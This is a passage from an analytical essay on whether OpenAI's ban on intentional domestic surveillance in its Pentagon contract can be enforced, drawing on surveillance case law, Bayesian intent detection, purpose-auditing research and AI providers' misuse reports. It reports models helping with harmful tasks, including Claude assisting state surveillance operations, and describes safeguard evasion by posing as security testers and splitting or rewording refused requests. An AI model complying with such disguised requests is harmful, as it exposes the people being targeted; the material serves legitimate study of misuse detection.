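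Other parts of the Pentagon have made similar purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency has received location data that included phones in the United States, and its lawyers approved the practice. Several military branches reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. Yet when someone on X asked whether the Pentagon could analyze commercial data at scale under OpenAI's contract, the company's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept called her answer false, citing a declassified 2022 report on the government's purchases. OpenAI may have relied on existing law to prevent such analysis, but the Pentagon does not interpret the law as prohibiting it.

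A 2024 policy framework for intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" purchased data. A dataset qualifies if it holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a minimal amount of information showing their pattern of life over time. Just Security objects that the framework leaves each agency to decide what these words mean. In a file covering a million phones, one agency could consider data on 10,000 Americans substantial, while another could decide that 1% of the file is too little to qualify.

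Before OpenAI announced its amendment, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that an agency that buys huge amounts of data and has AI analyze it may in effect be carrying out mass surveillance, and that the law does not prohibit this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

### Officers' motives and a program's purpose

In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court unanimously declined to examine police officers' motives for a traffic stop. In 1993, plainclothes officers in a Washington neighborhood known for drugs watched a truck wait too long at a stop sign, turn without signaling and speed off. They pulled it over, supposedly to give the driver a warning, and saw bags of crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The defendants argued that the traffic violations were a pretext, and that police could stop whomever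 they liked because almost every driver breaks some rule. The Court held that the stop was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment because the officers had probable cause to believe the driver had broken traffic laws.

In *Whren*, the officers' motives did not matter because the constitutional rule did not depend on them. Justice Scalia wrote that the Court's earlier cases did not rest mainly on the difficulty of proving intent, and that it seemed "somewhat easier" to work out one officer's intent than to guess what a hypothetical reasonable officer would have done. He accepted that a court would look at intent where a rule does depend on it, as the Equal Protection Clause does for racial discrimination.

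Four years later, in *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Court did examine purpose. Between August and November 1998, Indianapolis police had set up six roadblocks, stopped 1,161 vehicles without suspecting any particular driver, and led a drug-sniffing dog around each one. They arrested 104 people, 55 of them for drug crimes. The Court had previously approved roadblocks to catch drunk drivers and to police the border, but it struck down the Indianapolis roadblocks by six votes to three because their primary purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime.

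The city argued that the roadblocks also served lawful purposes, such as keeping impaired drivers off the road. The majority refused to uphold the program on the basis of these secondary purposes, since police could then justify almost any roadblock by adding a license check. It also cautioned that judges should examine only the program's purpose and should not "probe the minds of individual officers".

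Programs leave better evidence of purpose than individuals do. The Indianapolis police described their roadblocks as drug checkpoints in written directives and put up signs warning drivers of a narcotics checkpoint ahead. In an AI deployment, the equivalent evidence might be a purchase order, a standing instruction to the system or a search that runs every night. If a unit had the system list visitors to American mosques each evening, its purpose would be fairly clear even if no analyst disclosed it. But Indianapolis did not dispute its program's purpose, and agencies do not publicly announce the purpose of a classified program.

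### From surveillance law to AI contracts

Critics of OpenAI's clause argue partly by analogy with this history. The argument is strongest when it includes all of these premises:

1. Surveillance rules that turn on purpose leave out data on Americans that the government expects but does not seek.
2. The government reads limiting words in its own favor, often in secret.
3. Judges rarely look behind the purpose that officials state.
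4. OpenAI's clause uses similar words, and the same government will apply them.

According to this argument, the Pentagon will be able to analyze Americans' data on a large scale, and nobody will be able to show that it did so for a forbidden purpose.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Section 702 allows foreseen collection of Americans' data, and the Pentagon's manual allows collection whether or not a unit expects to obtain such data. Section 215 adds little support, because the NSA wanted everyone's records and did not need to call any of them incidental.

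Section 215 does support the claim about secret interpretation. For seven years the public did not know that "relevant" had been read to cover nearly every phone call. But the government had persuaded judges of the surveillance court to accept that reading, and it later lost before judges who heard from both sides. The episode is a reason to expect an aggressive reading from the Pentagon, but it does not suggest that the reading would survive a challenge.

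The premise about judges is the weakest. *In re Sealed Case* required judges to rely on the certifying official because the statute made that official responsible for stating the purpose. OpenAI's published clause does not give anyone that responsibility. *Whren* concerned a rule that made motive irrelevant, whereas the word "intentionally" makes the user's state of mind part of the promise. *Edmond* shows that judges will examine a program's purpose when the rule depends on it, and will not accept a lawful secondary purpose as a justification.

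The last premise depends on the Pentagon being allowed to apply its own definitions to the contract. The text gives some support for this. OpenAI's February terms on private information cite Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives. The March sentence on intentional surveillance cites the Fourth Amendment and two statutes but not the order, and this omission slightly favors OpenAI. But the list begins with "including", so the Pentagon can argue that the order is also one of the "applicable laws".

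### How a contract changes the comparison

As a party to the contract, OpenAI negotiated its clause and can object to the Pentagon's reading of it, whereas the government is usually alone before the surveillance court. The law also let the phone companies petition that court to challenge the Section 215 orders, but the Second Circuit thought they had little incentive to do so. They were unlikely to want to antagonize the government, the statute protected them from liability if they complied, and the privacy at stake belonged to their customers.

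OpenAI has some of the same reasons to stay quiet as the phone companies did. The Americans in a purchased dataset are not parties to its contract and may not be its customers. The Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic after it refused to drop its restrictions, and by May 2026 had deals with eight companies for AI on its classified networks, so OpenAI knows that a dispute could hurt its business and that it has competitors. But OpenAI announced its restriction publicly and would suffer some embarrassment if it ignored a known breach, whereas the phone companies were under orders they had not written and could not discuss. As a party to the contract, OpenAI could challenge a breach, though it may not want to.

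According to Just Security, the Pentagon does not count its large purchases of data as mass domestic surveillance. It would struggle to take that position under the clause, which also names commercial data. The analogy with Executive Order 12333 therefore does not hold for an official who buys data in order to track Americans. It still applies to a unit that buys a dataset for the information on foreign phones, because the clause's word "deliberate" resembles the manual's test for distinguishing intentional from incidental collection.

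The timing of AI analysis weakens the analogy further. The manual classifies data as intentionally or incidentally collected according to what the unit sought when it obtained the data. An analyst who later asks an AI system about the data makes a new decision with its own purpose. Just Security gives the example of asking which people in a dataset are likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement. Language models can infer political views from text that never states them, so the answer may contain information about Americans that was not in the data the Pentagon bought. It would make little sense to treat that answer as incidentally collected just because the raw data was.

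Besides relying on its narrow definition of surveillance, the Pentagon could argue that nobody looks at most of the records a machine processes. The government made a similar argument in *ACLU v. Clapper*, telling the Second Circuit that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury unless someone reviewed their call records. The court replied that the NSA's computers searched every record in the database each time an analyst ran a query. Using a machine "might lessen the intrusion", but the plaintiffs could still object to it. The court was deciding whether the plaintiffs could sue, not what "surveillance" means, so OpenAI could use its reasoning but could not rely on it as precedent.

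The later timing helps OpenAI most when the question is about Americans. It helps much less when the analyst is looking for couriers, because the new decision to run the search still isn't aimed at Americans.

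## What a query can show about the purpose behind it

The sceptic's second premise is that forbidden and permitted uses of an AI system look the same in the queries. Suppose someone packing for a camping trip and someone who wants to burn down a barn both ask a chatbot how to make a fire without matches. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' safety limits, includes this question and pairs each of its queries with a harmless motive and a malicious one.

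Nobody could tell the camper from the arsonist by reading the question. A provider could still estimate how likely each is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what would change that estimate.

### Identical words

In its odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the user has a forbidden purpose, divided by the probability of seeing it if she doesn't.

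In the phone-data case, suppose that one in every 1,000 analysts who run such searches wants to track Americans. The odds that a given analyst is one of them are 1 to 999. If analysts of both kinds are equally likely to type "find suspicious travel in this data", the likelihood ratio is one, so the odds stay at 1 to 999 no matter how clever the reader of the query is.

Some wording reveals a purpose. A user with a prohibited purpose would be far more likely than one with a permitted purpose to ask, "Which Americans visited this mosque?" But a user who wants to hide her purpose can choose neutral words, and then only context can change the estimate: who she is, what she asked before, and what she does with the answer.

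Suppose the analyst gets her list of 2,000 phones, asks which of them spend most nights in the United States, and opens only those travel histories. If 60% of analysts tracking Americans would do this, but only 0.3% of honest ones, the likelihood ratio is 200. The odds rise to 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%. She then tells the system to leave those phones out of its written summary. If 20% of the first group would do that and 0.2% of the second, the ratio is 100, and the probability rises to about 95%. (Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among analysts with the same purpose, those who do one of these things are no more likely to do the other.)

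These percentages are invented, and a provider with few confirmed cases of misuse would struggle to estimate the real ones. The calculation depends heavily on how often honest analysts do the same thing. An honest analyst looking for couriers might sort the phones by country to delete the American ones, so sorting them is weak evidence of misuse. Opening only the American histories is much harder to explain as honest work.

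AI companies already use context in this way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, discusses a user who asks for sensitive medical information. Given the same request, the model should be more willing to answer if the business deploying it says that it works with intensive-care teams, and more cautious if the business warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable.

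What users say about themselves is weaker evidence, because anyone can type it. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested models on requests that could help either attackers or defenders of computer systems. Claims such as that the user was carrying out a security test for a client changed some models' responses but had little effect on others.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

When misuse is rare, a detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. For example, a provider might handle 10 million queries a day, of which 100 have a forbidden purpose. If its detector catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce 95 true alarms and 99,999 false ones each day, so only about one alarm in 1,050 will be right. Overlooking the rarity of misuse when judging an alarm is known as the base-rate fallacy.

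| Share of innocent queries flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

If a human reviewer spent ten minutes on each alarm, the provider would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers in the first row and 23 in the second. A large company could afford 23, but those reviewers would still see more than ten innocent queries for every forbidden one, and could not tell the two apart by rereading the text. They would need to look at the user's other queries, find out her job, and perhaps ask her to explain.

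Computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful a system for detecting hackers can be. According to course slides from UBC (2012), his example has a million log records a day, one or two break-ins and a single security officer. In an earlier version, Axelsson (1999) concluded that the false alarm rate might have to be as low as one in 100,000. The last row of the table uses that rate, and slightly more than half of its alarms are still false.

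The table is also based on the favorable assumption that the detector can pick up some difference between forbidden and innocent queries. If a forbidden query and an innocent one provide the detector with the same information, the detector will flag both or neither, so catching 95% of such forbidden queries would mean flagging 95% of the innocent queries that match them.

Counting alarms by user instead of by query makes it much easier to identify the people misusing a service. Suppose 100,000 people each send 100 queries a day, and five of them send all the forbidden queries, 20 each. If the detector flags 95% of forbidden queries and 0.01% of innocent ones, each of the five will set off about 19 alarms a day. If false alarms fall at random, only about one honest user across the whole service will set off three or more in a day every two months. A provider that investigated anyone with three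 alarms in a day would therefore find all five on the first day and investigate almost nobody else.

Some users will trigger more false alarms than others, though. An analyst who studies foreign influence on immigrant communities might set off several every day. Waiting for more alarms before acting also lets through anyone who needs only one forbidden search. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

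How sure a provider must be of a user's intent depends on what it plans to do. Anthropic wants its model to refuse some requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, even when the user is probably a legitimate vaccine researcher, because the rare malicious user could kill so many people. A small chance of harmful intent can justify refusing a request, but it would not justify telling the Pentagon that one of its analysts had broken the contract.

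### Purpose as part of a plan

Bayes' rule does not define acting for a purpose, but *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes a definition precise enough for a computer to apply. The paper addresses rules such as the American health privacy rule that lets hospital staff use patients' records for treatment but not for gossip. Earlier software for enforcing such rules assumed that someone had already labeled each action with its purpose.

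Under their definition, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose, whether or not the plan works. For example, a doctor who orders a test to diagnose a patient orders it for treatment, even if the result is useless.

They model planning as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of making decisions one after another when the results are uncertain. It has five parts:

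- the states, or situations, that a person can be in
- the actions open to her
- the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state
- a reward for each action in each state, which here measures how well the action serves the purpose
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

A person who plans perfectly for a purpose always picks an action with the highest expected total reward, counting the immediate reward and discounted future rewards. Tschantz and colleagues add that she takes no pointless steps, meaning that she stops if doing nothing more would serve the purpose equally well.

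### Auditing a doctor

In one example, a hospital doctor also owns a private practice that runs a special test on X-rays. He is allowed to send patients' records there only for treatment. An auditor sees that he has sent a record and wants to know whether he did it to treat the patient or to earn the fee.

The auditor builds a model of the doctor's situation. Nine times out of ten, an X-ray is clear enough for the doctor to diagnose the patient at once. Otherwise he needs the special test, which leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points towards treatment, and sending the record is worth nothing in itself. The example doesn't specify a discount factor, so suppose it is 0.9.

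If the X-ray was clear, diagnosing the patient immediately scores 12. Sending the record first delays the diagnosis by one step and scores 0.9 × 12, or 10.8. No doctor planning perfectly for treatment would have sent the record, so the auditor concludes that the doctor broke the rule.

If the X-ray was unclear, sending the record scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 12, or 8.64, more than any other action. A doctor who cared only about treatment would have sent it, and so would one who cared only about the fee. Because the log fits both motives, the auditor can't reach a conclusion. Tschantz and colleagues say that such a doctor has "tenable deniability". In an earlier version, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), they wrote that an auditor "can never be sure of the purposes behind an action".

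They consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed a rule about intent, but they don't think this matters much, because a doctor whose log passes the audit is doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. That is some reassurance to the doctor's patient, but less to an American whose travel history an analyst has read. If the analyst's real aim was to get the history, she may later use it in ways that her log does not record.

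### "Only for" and "not for"

The hospital's rule allows an action only for a named purpose, while OpenAI's clause forbids a named purpose. This changes what an auditor can prove. Under OpenAI's clause, he checks whether the analyst's log fits a good plan for tracking Americans. He can clear her if it doesn't, but a match doesn't prove that she broke the rule, because the same steps may also fit a good plan for finding couriers.

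Tschantz and colleagues suggest that auditors of such rules focus on logs that fit the forbidden purpose and no permitted one. The log of the analyst who opened only the American histories might be an example. But OpenAI's agreement allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and an auditor can't check a log against every lawful purpose. The check would be much easier if the analyst had to state her purpose before searching, as FBI agents must now do when they search for Americans in Section 702 data. The auditor could then ask whether her searches made sense for that purpose.

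The auditor's answer would only be as good as his model. Suppose he assumes that all the couriers are foreign, but the analyst has learned that the group recruits Americans. Opening the American histories first would then be sensible, and the auditor would be accusing an honest analyst. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that auditors need to know a lot about how people could have behaved, and that real people do not plan as well as the model requires. Computing time was also a problem in 2012, when analyzing a doctor with just three patients took up to 12 hours on their laptop. Faster machines shorten the analysis, but someone still has to decide what each action is worth.

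The model might be more useful to hospitals before anyone acts than afterwards. The researchers used it to estimate when a doctor should read the record of a patient who might never come in, instead of spending the time on general study. If the chance that this patient would be the next one was 1 in 100, reading the record had to improve treatment about 97 times as much as studying did. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, it had to improve treatment about 9,700 times as much. A large hospital could simply tell doctors to read a stranger's record only if there is reason to expect the patient.

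### What people mean by "purpose"

Tschantz and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people share their definition. They analyzed answers from 187 participants recruited online. Each participant read about a hospital that shares records with outside specialists only to treat patients, and about a case worker who shared a patient's record. The researchers varied whether her goal was to treat the patient or to cut the hospital's costs, and whether the treatment succeeded.

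When she wanted to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% thought she had obeyed the rule. When she wanted to cut costs and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% thought she had broken it and 24% thought she had obeyed it. Most people judged her by her aim rather than the result. Some of the 24% explained that she had done just what someone trying to treat the patient would have. By their reasoning, an analyst with a forbidden motive would comply as long as she stuck to what an honest colleague would do.

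The survey included the case worker's goal, which an auditor doesn't know. Describing her plan may also have prompted participants to think in terms of plans.

Tschantz and colleagues mention one finding that conflicts with their definition. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who doesn't care about the environment and approves a profitable project knowing that it will harm the environment. Most said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the project would instead help the environment, most said he did not help it intentionally. People seem readier to call a side effect intentional when it is bad. This gives OpenAI some support for reading "intentionally" to cover surveillance that an analyst foresees but does not want. However, a judge interpreting a contract between a company and a government department may not give much weight to everyday usage.

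### Bad purposes and bad planning

The only defense left to the doctor who sent a clear X-ray to his own practice is that he misread it. The auditor's proof assumed that the doctor was good at his job, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that every auditor needs some assumption of this kind.

They describe a person with two components. One is a reward function, which represents what she wants. The other is a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any set of wants, there is some planner that would produce that behavior from those wants. At least three explanations therefore fit the analyst who opened only the American histories:

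- She wanted to track Americans and went about it sensibly.
- She wanted to find foreign couriers and was bad at it.
- She wanted above all to leave Americans alone, and always does whatever serves her wishes worst.

The last explanation is absurd, but even an observer who could predict everything she would ever do could not rule it out from her behavior alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reliably reveal what she wants either. If one explanation fits, reversing both her wants and her way of planning gives another that fits equally well and is about as simple. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as the theory that she wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

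People nevertheless judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation. An auditor is entitled to use them too. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later worked out how much uncertainty about a person's wants remains under the usual assumptions, and how far the person's behavior can depart from those assumptions before the conclusions go wrong.

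The theorem applies to every judgment anyone makes about another person's goals, so it is not a special objection to usage restrictions. But the explanation that the analyst was bad at her job is realistic, as the case of the FBI analyst who misunderstood the query rules shows.

### How courts infer intent

A rule about purpose can be enforced even though nobody can see into another person's mind. Courts convict people of fraud and attempted murder, which both require proof of intent. Defendants rarely admit what they intended, so judges and juries routinely infer it from other evidence.

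Repetition is often the most persuasive evidence of purpose. In 1915 an English jury convicted George Joseph Smith of murdering a wife who had drowned in her bath. One such drowning could have been an accident, but two other women who had gone through marriage ceremonies with him had also drowned in their baths, and he stood to gain from each death.

Courts also look at concealment. In *Global-Tech*, a deep fryer manufacturer had hidden its copying from its own lawyer, and the court counted this against it. Sometimes people state their purpose outright, as the Indianapolis police did when they put up signs announcing a narcotics checkpoint.

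Rejecting a less harmful alternative can also be evidence of purpose. If an employer's hiring test excludes many Black applicants, and the employer refuses another test that would serve its needs equally well and exclude fewer, American courts may treat the refusal as a sign that the test was a pretext for discrimination. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), a case about racial discrimination in zoning, the Supreme Court told judges to also consider departures from normal procedure.

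Chatbot conversations are already used as evidence in US court cases, and they lack the legal privilege that protects what clients tell their lawyers, according to IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence in US Court Cases* (2026). A Missouri student who had damaged 17 vehicles asked ChatGPT about it afterwards and received advice on avoiding detection, according to Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026). The police obtained the transcript, and he pleaded guilty. IBTimes UK's *Could ChatGPT Chats Become Court Evidence?* (2026) reports that a teenager's conversations may become evidence of his state of mind in a Massachusetts murder case.

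These cases are evidence against the claim that purpose is unknowable, but they don't show that a provider could find misuse on its own. In both, someone had already committed a crime, and the police had a suspect. If a provider screens 10 million queries and 100 of them are forbidden, the odds that any given query is forbidden are about 1 to 100,000. A clue with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would largely confirm a serious suspicion about one analyst, but as a screening test it would flag about 100 innocent queries for every forbidden one. Logs are therefore much more useful for following up a whistleblower's tip than for discovering a breach.

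### What an AI log contains

All four kinds of evidence can turn up in the log of an AI system, though never completely.

| Evidence | What a log might contain | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Searches for Americans every evening | Searches that colleagues run for the analyst under their own names |
| Concealment | A request that she splits into harmless-looking parts after the system refuses it | Work that she moves to another system |
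| Statements | The reason she gives for a search, or a standing instruction from her unit | Emails, meetings and spoken orders |
| Missed alternatives | A filter for removing American phones that she switches off | A cleaner dataset that her unit could have bought |

Each of these clues can have an innocent explanation. Honest users also reword requests that a system refuses, often because the refusal was a mistake. An analyst may switch off a filter because it mistakenly removes foreign phones. A provider would need to know how often honest analysts do these things, and on a military system the provider might have little data for comparison.

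An AI log has one advantage over most evidence of intent, which is that a user usually has to tell the system what she wants in words, and explain further if the first answer doesn't help. The log may therefore contain a long record of what she found useful and what she asked for next, whereas searching a database by hand leaves a list of search terms.

The sceptic is therefore right that a single neutral query doesn't reveal its purpose, but a series of queries can. If an analyst asks the AI system to pick the Americans out of her list, the log will show the request. But she could instead download all 2,000 travel histories and sort them in a spreadsheet. The step that reveals her purpose would then happen on the Pentagon's computers, and the AI log would contain only a request to find suspicious travel.

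## How well AI companies detect harmful intent in practice

Most published measurements of how AI systems handle harmful intent cover only single requests. Providers also monitor accounts over weeks or months and describe some of the misuse they catch, but readers can't tell from these descriptions how many other misusers the providers missed.

### One task, three intentions

A model may refuse a harmful request because it detected the user's purpose or because the request contained an alarming word. To separate these explanations, *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 115 sets of prompts, each about a single task. Each set contains a prompt with a clearly harmless purpose, one that states or strongly implies a harmful purpose, and a dual-use prompt that leaves the purpose open. Each also includes four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt, for a total of 805 prompts.

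The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write the prompts and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 check that the task and the level of detail stayed the same within each set. Four students then reviewed the sets. Claude also graded the answers of 20 models, marking each answer as safe or unsafe and scoring its helpfulness. The main measures were:

- Mean safety, the share of answers that are safe.
- Triplet safety, the share of sets in which a model answers the harmless, dual-use and harmful versions all safely.
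- Utility, the helpfulness of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, except that an unsafe answer scores 0.

A model that answers 90% of each kind of prompt safely has a mean safety of 90%. Its triplet safety is also 90% if its failures all fall in the same sets, but only 70% if every failure falls in a different set. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

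GPT-5.4 also had the highest average utility, at 0.56, while the average across all models was 0.42. No model could score close to 1, because little useful help can safely be given to someone with a harmful purpose. On dual-use prompts alone, the average was 0.48, and models lost utility mostly by answering unsafely rather than by being too cautious. When a model answered both the harmless and the dual-use version of a task safely, its utility was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version.

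Uppaal and colleagues compared each model's answers to five wordings of the same dual-use request. On average, all five answers were safe in 53% of cases and all five were unsafe in 21%. In the other cases, about 25%, the model was inconsistent, answering some wordings safely and others unsafely. The user's purpose was equally unclear in all five wordings, so differences in purpose can't explain why a model's answers varied.

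Privacy and data misuse, the domain closest to surveillance, had some of the lowest triplet safety, along with dangerous substances. Unlike dangerous substances, it also scored poorly for utility on dual-use prompts, so the models struggled to give answers about personal data that were both useful and safe. They were also less consistent when users wanted an explanation or troubleshooting than when they wanted a plan, perhaps because a harmful step-by-step plan is easier to recognize.

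Models sometimes gave unsafe answers even when they could recognize the risk. The researchers took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the model whether it should answer them fully, answer with limits or refuse. Some models often chose to answer fully, so they had apparently missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose to limit its answer or refuse, even though it had given unsafe details the first time.

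Claude's grading may have been too lenient. When the students scored 120 answers from one model, they rated its dual-use answers as more harmful than Claude did, by an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 3. If the students were right, the results overstate how safe the models were. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since the test.

A bigger limitation for usage restrictions is that OpenSafeIntent's harmful prompts state or hint at their purpose, whereas a real user can leave it out. In the phone-data case, an analyst who wants to track Americans has no reason to say so, and her request would look like one of the dual-use prompts. OpenSafeIntent grades how carefully a model answers those prompts, since they contain no hidden purpose to detect. The test also uses synthetic single messages, so it cannot measure what a model would learn from a long conversation.

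### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI used to train its models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* why the company stopped relying on that decision for ambiguous requests. They asked o3, a model with the older training, for technical details about igniting a fireworks material from a distance. It answered fully when the question read like an engineering problem but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

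OpenAI first used the new method in GPT-5. During training, the model earns a reward equal to the helpfulness of its answer multiplied by the answer's safety, each scored from 0 to 1, so even a very helpful answer earns nothing if it scores 0 for safety. The model can do better by giving general information, or by refusing and suggesting a safe alternative. OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behavior to match, and graders now assess whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, instead of whether the user seems to want instructions for one.

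Yuan and colleagues tested the new training by comparing two versions of a smaller model, identical except for that training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version with the new training was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, except for being slightly less safe on openly malicious prompts about illicit activity. GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, but those models differ in many other ways.

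People who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

| Models compared | Safety training | Answers rated safe | Chosen as more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful than o3's. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

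By adopting this method, OpenAI conceded that a model often cannot tell a user's intent from a prompt. This supports the sceptic's second premise, at least for single requests. About seven months later, the company announced a restriction on the Pentagon's use of its models that depends on the user's intent.

OpenAI still takes into account any purpose that the user reveals. If someone says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse him even general information that it would give to anyone else. But users no longer get a full answer just because they seem innocent.

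Keeping an answer general does not always make it safe. In OpenSafeIntent, Claude judged 58% of high-level answers to dual-use prompts unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that instead, Claude judged only 19% of answers unsafe. The comparison may make high-level answers look worse than they are, since models may give them more often when prompts are riskiest.

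Judging the answer would help less in the phone-data case, because an analyst looking for couriers needs to know where particular phones went, whereas a general explanation may satisfy a chemistry teacher. The system could leave out phones that spend most nights in the United States, regardless of who asked or why. OpenAI would then enforce a restriction based on effect, which is stricter than the one it announced.

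### Signals beyond one message

A provider may be able to see a user's earlier conversations, how often they use the system, and whether their account shares connections or working methods with other accounts. Anthropic used this kind of evidence to uncover a hacking campaign in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organizations and broke into a handful.

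The operators got Claude to help by posing as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms who were running defensive tests. They gave it separate technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second.

The disguise worked on the model long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, worked out how far the attack had spread and notified affected organizations. Honest security testers also automate their work and probe many systems, so such activity is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a crime, though an honest tester can name the client who authorized the test.

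Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigations. The human investigations matter because users can sometimes get past a model's refusal by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller ones.

Government surveillance is closer to the phone-data case than hacking is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026, many of them the work of officials or their contractors. The clues came from several places:

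- **What users revealed.** One user in China disclosed that he or she was an information security officer for the state. Others told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the Chinese government.
- **Repeated work.** A local state security bureau had Claude produce daily briefings on dissidents in a government format.
- **Links between accounts.** Investigators found 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units that fed the same surveillance database. Two of the Chinese operations used the same VPN exit point.
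- **Outside information.** One user's surveillance platform closely matched a company brochure that journalists had described in 2023. In a separate case of political manipulation in Kenya, the first tip came from OpenAI.

A user's purpose was often easier to establish than their identity. One person used Claude to profile and recruit informants who could report on Uyghur fighters in Syria. The conversations made the purpose clear, but Anthropic had only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of the agency itself.

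Claude often helped before anyone intervened. It complied with requests from one Chinese surveillance operation over many sessions. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people, but the company's safeguards let through many of their requests to build surveillance software. Software requests are harder to judge because either a marketing department or a secret police force can use a tool that collects social media posts.

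Account monitoring can therefore uncover a purpose that a single request hides. How often it does so is unknown, because the cases came from accounts that Anthropic had already caught. The company describes them as its most notable cases, not typical ones. A count of bans also doesn't show how many honest users investigators examined or wrongly banned.

### Checking who the user is

Companies also relax some safeguards for professionals who prove their identity. The espionage group could claim to work for a security firm just by typing it, but it would have needed to produce evidence to get these safeguards relaxed.

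Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized attacks to test a system's defenses | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
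| Specialized | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can submit a recognized accreditation. A government red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses, must name its leader, prove its expertise and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the highest tier together. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in every tier and prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent.

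In August 2026 OpenAI announced two tiers of its Daybreak program, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Blue gives approved defenders a general model with safeguards adjusted for their work, while Red gives access to specialized cybersecurity models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and, since 1 September, sign in with a physical security key. The company also considers the applicant's intended use, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

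The program's terms still restrict use partly by purpose. OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Malay application page with English legal terms, limits access to "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". Government users may do only lawful, authorized defensive work for an approved mission, and may not carry out offensive operations. Giving false information on the application is a material breach, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

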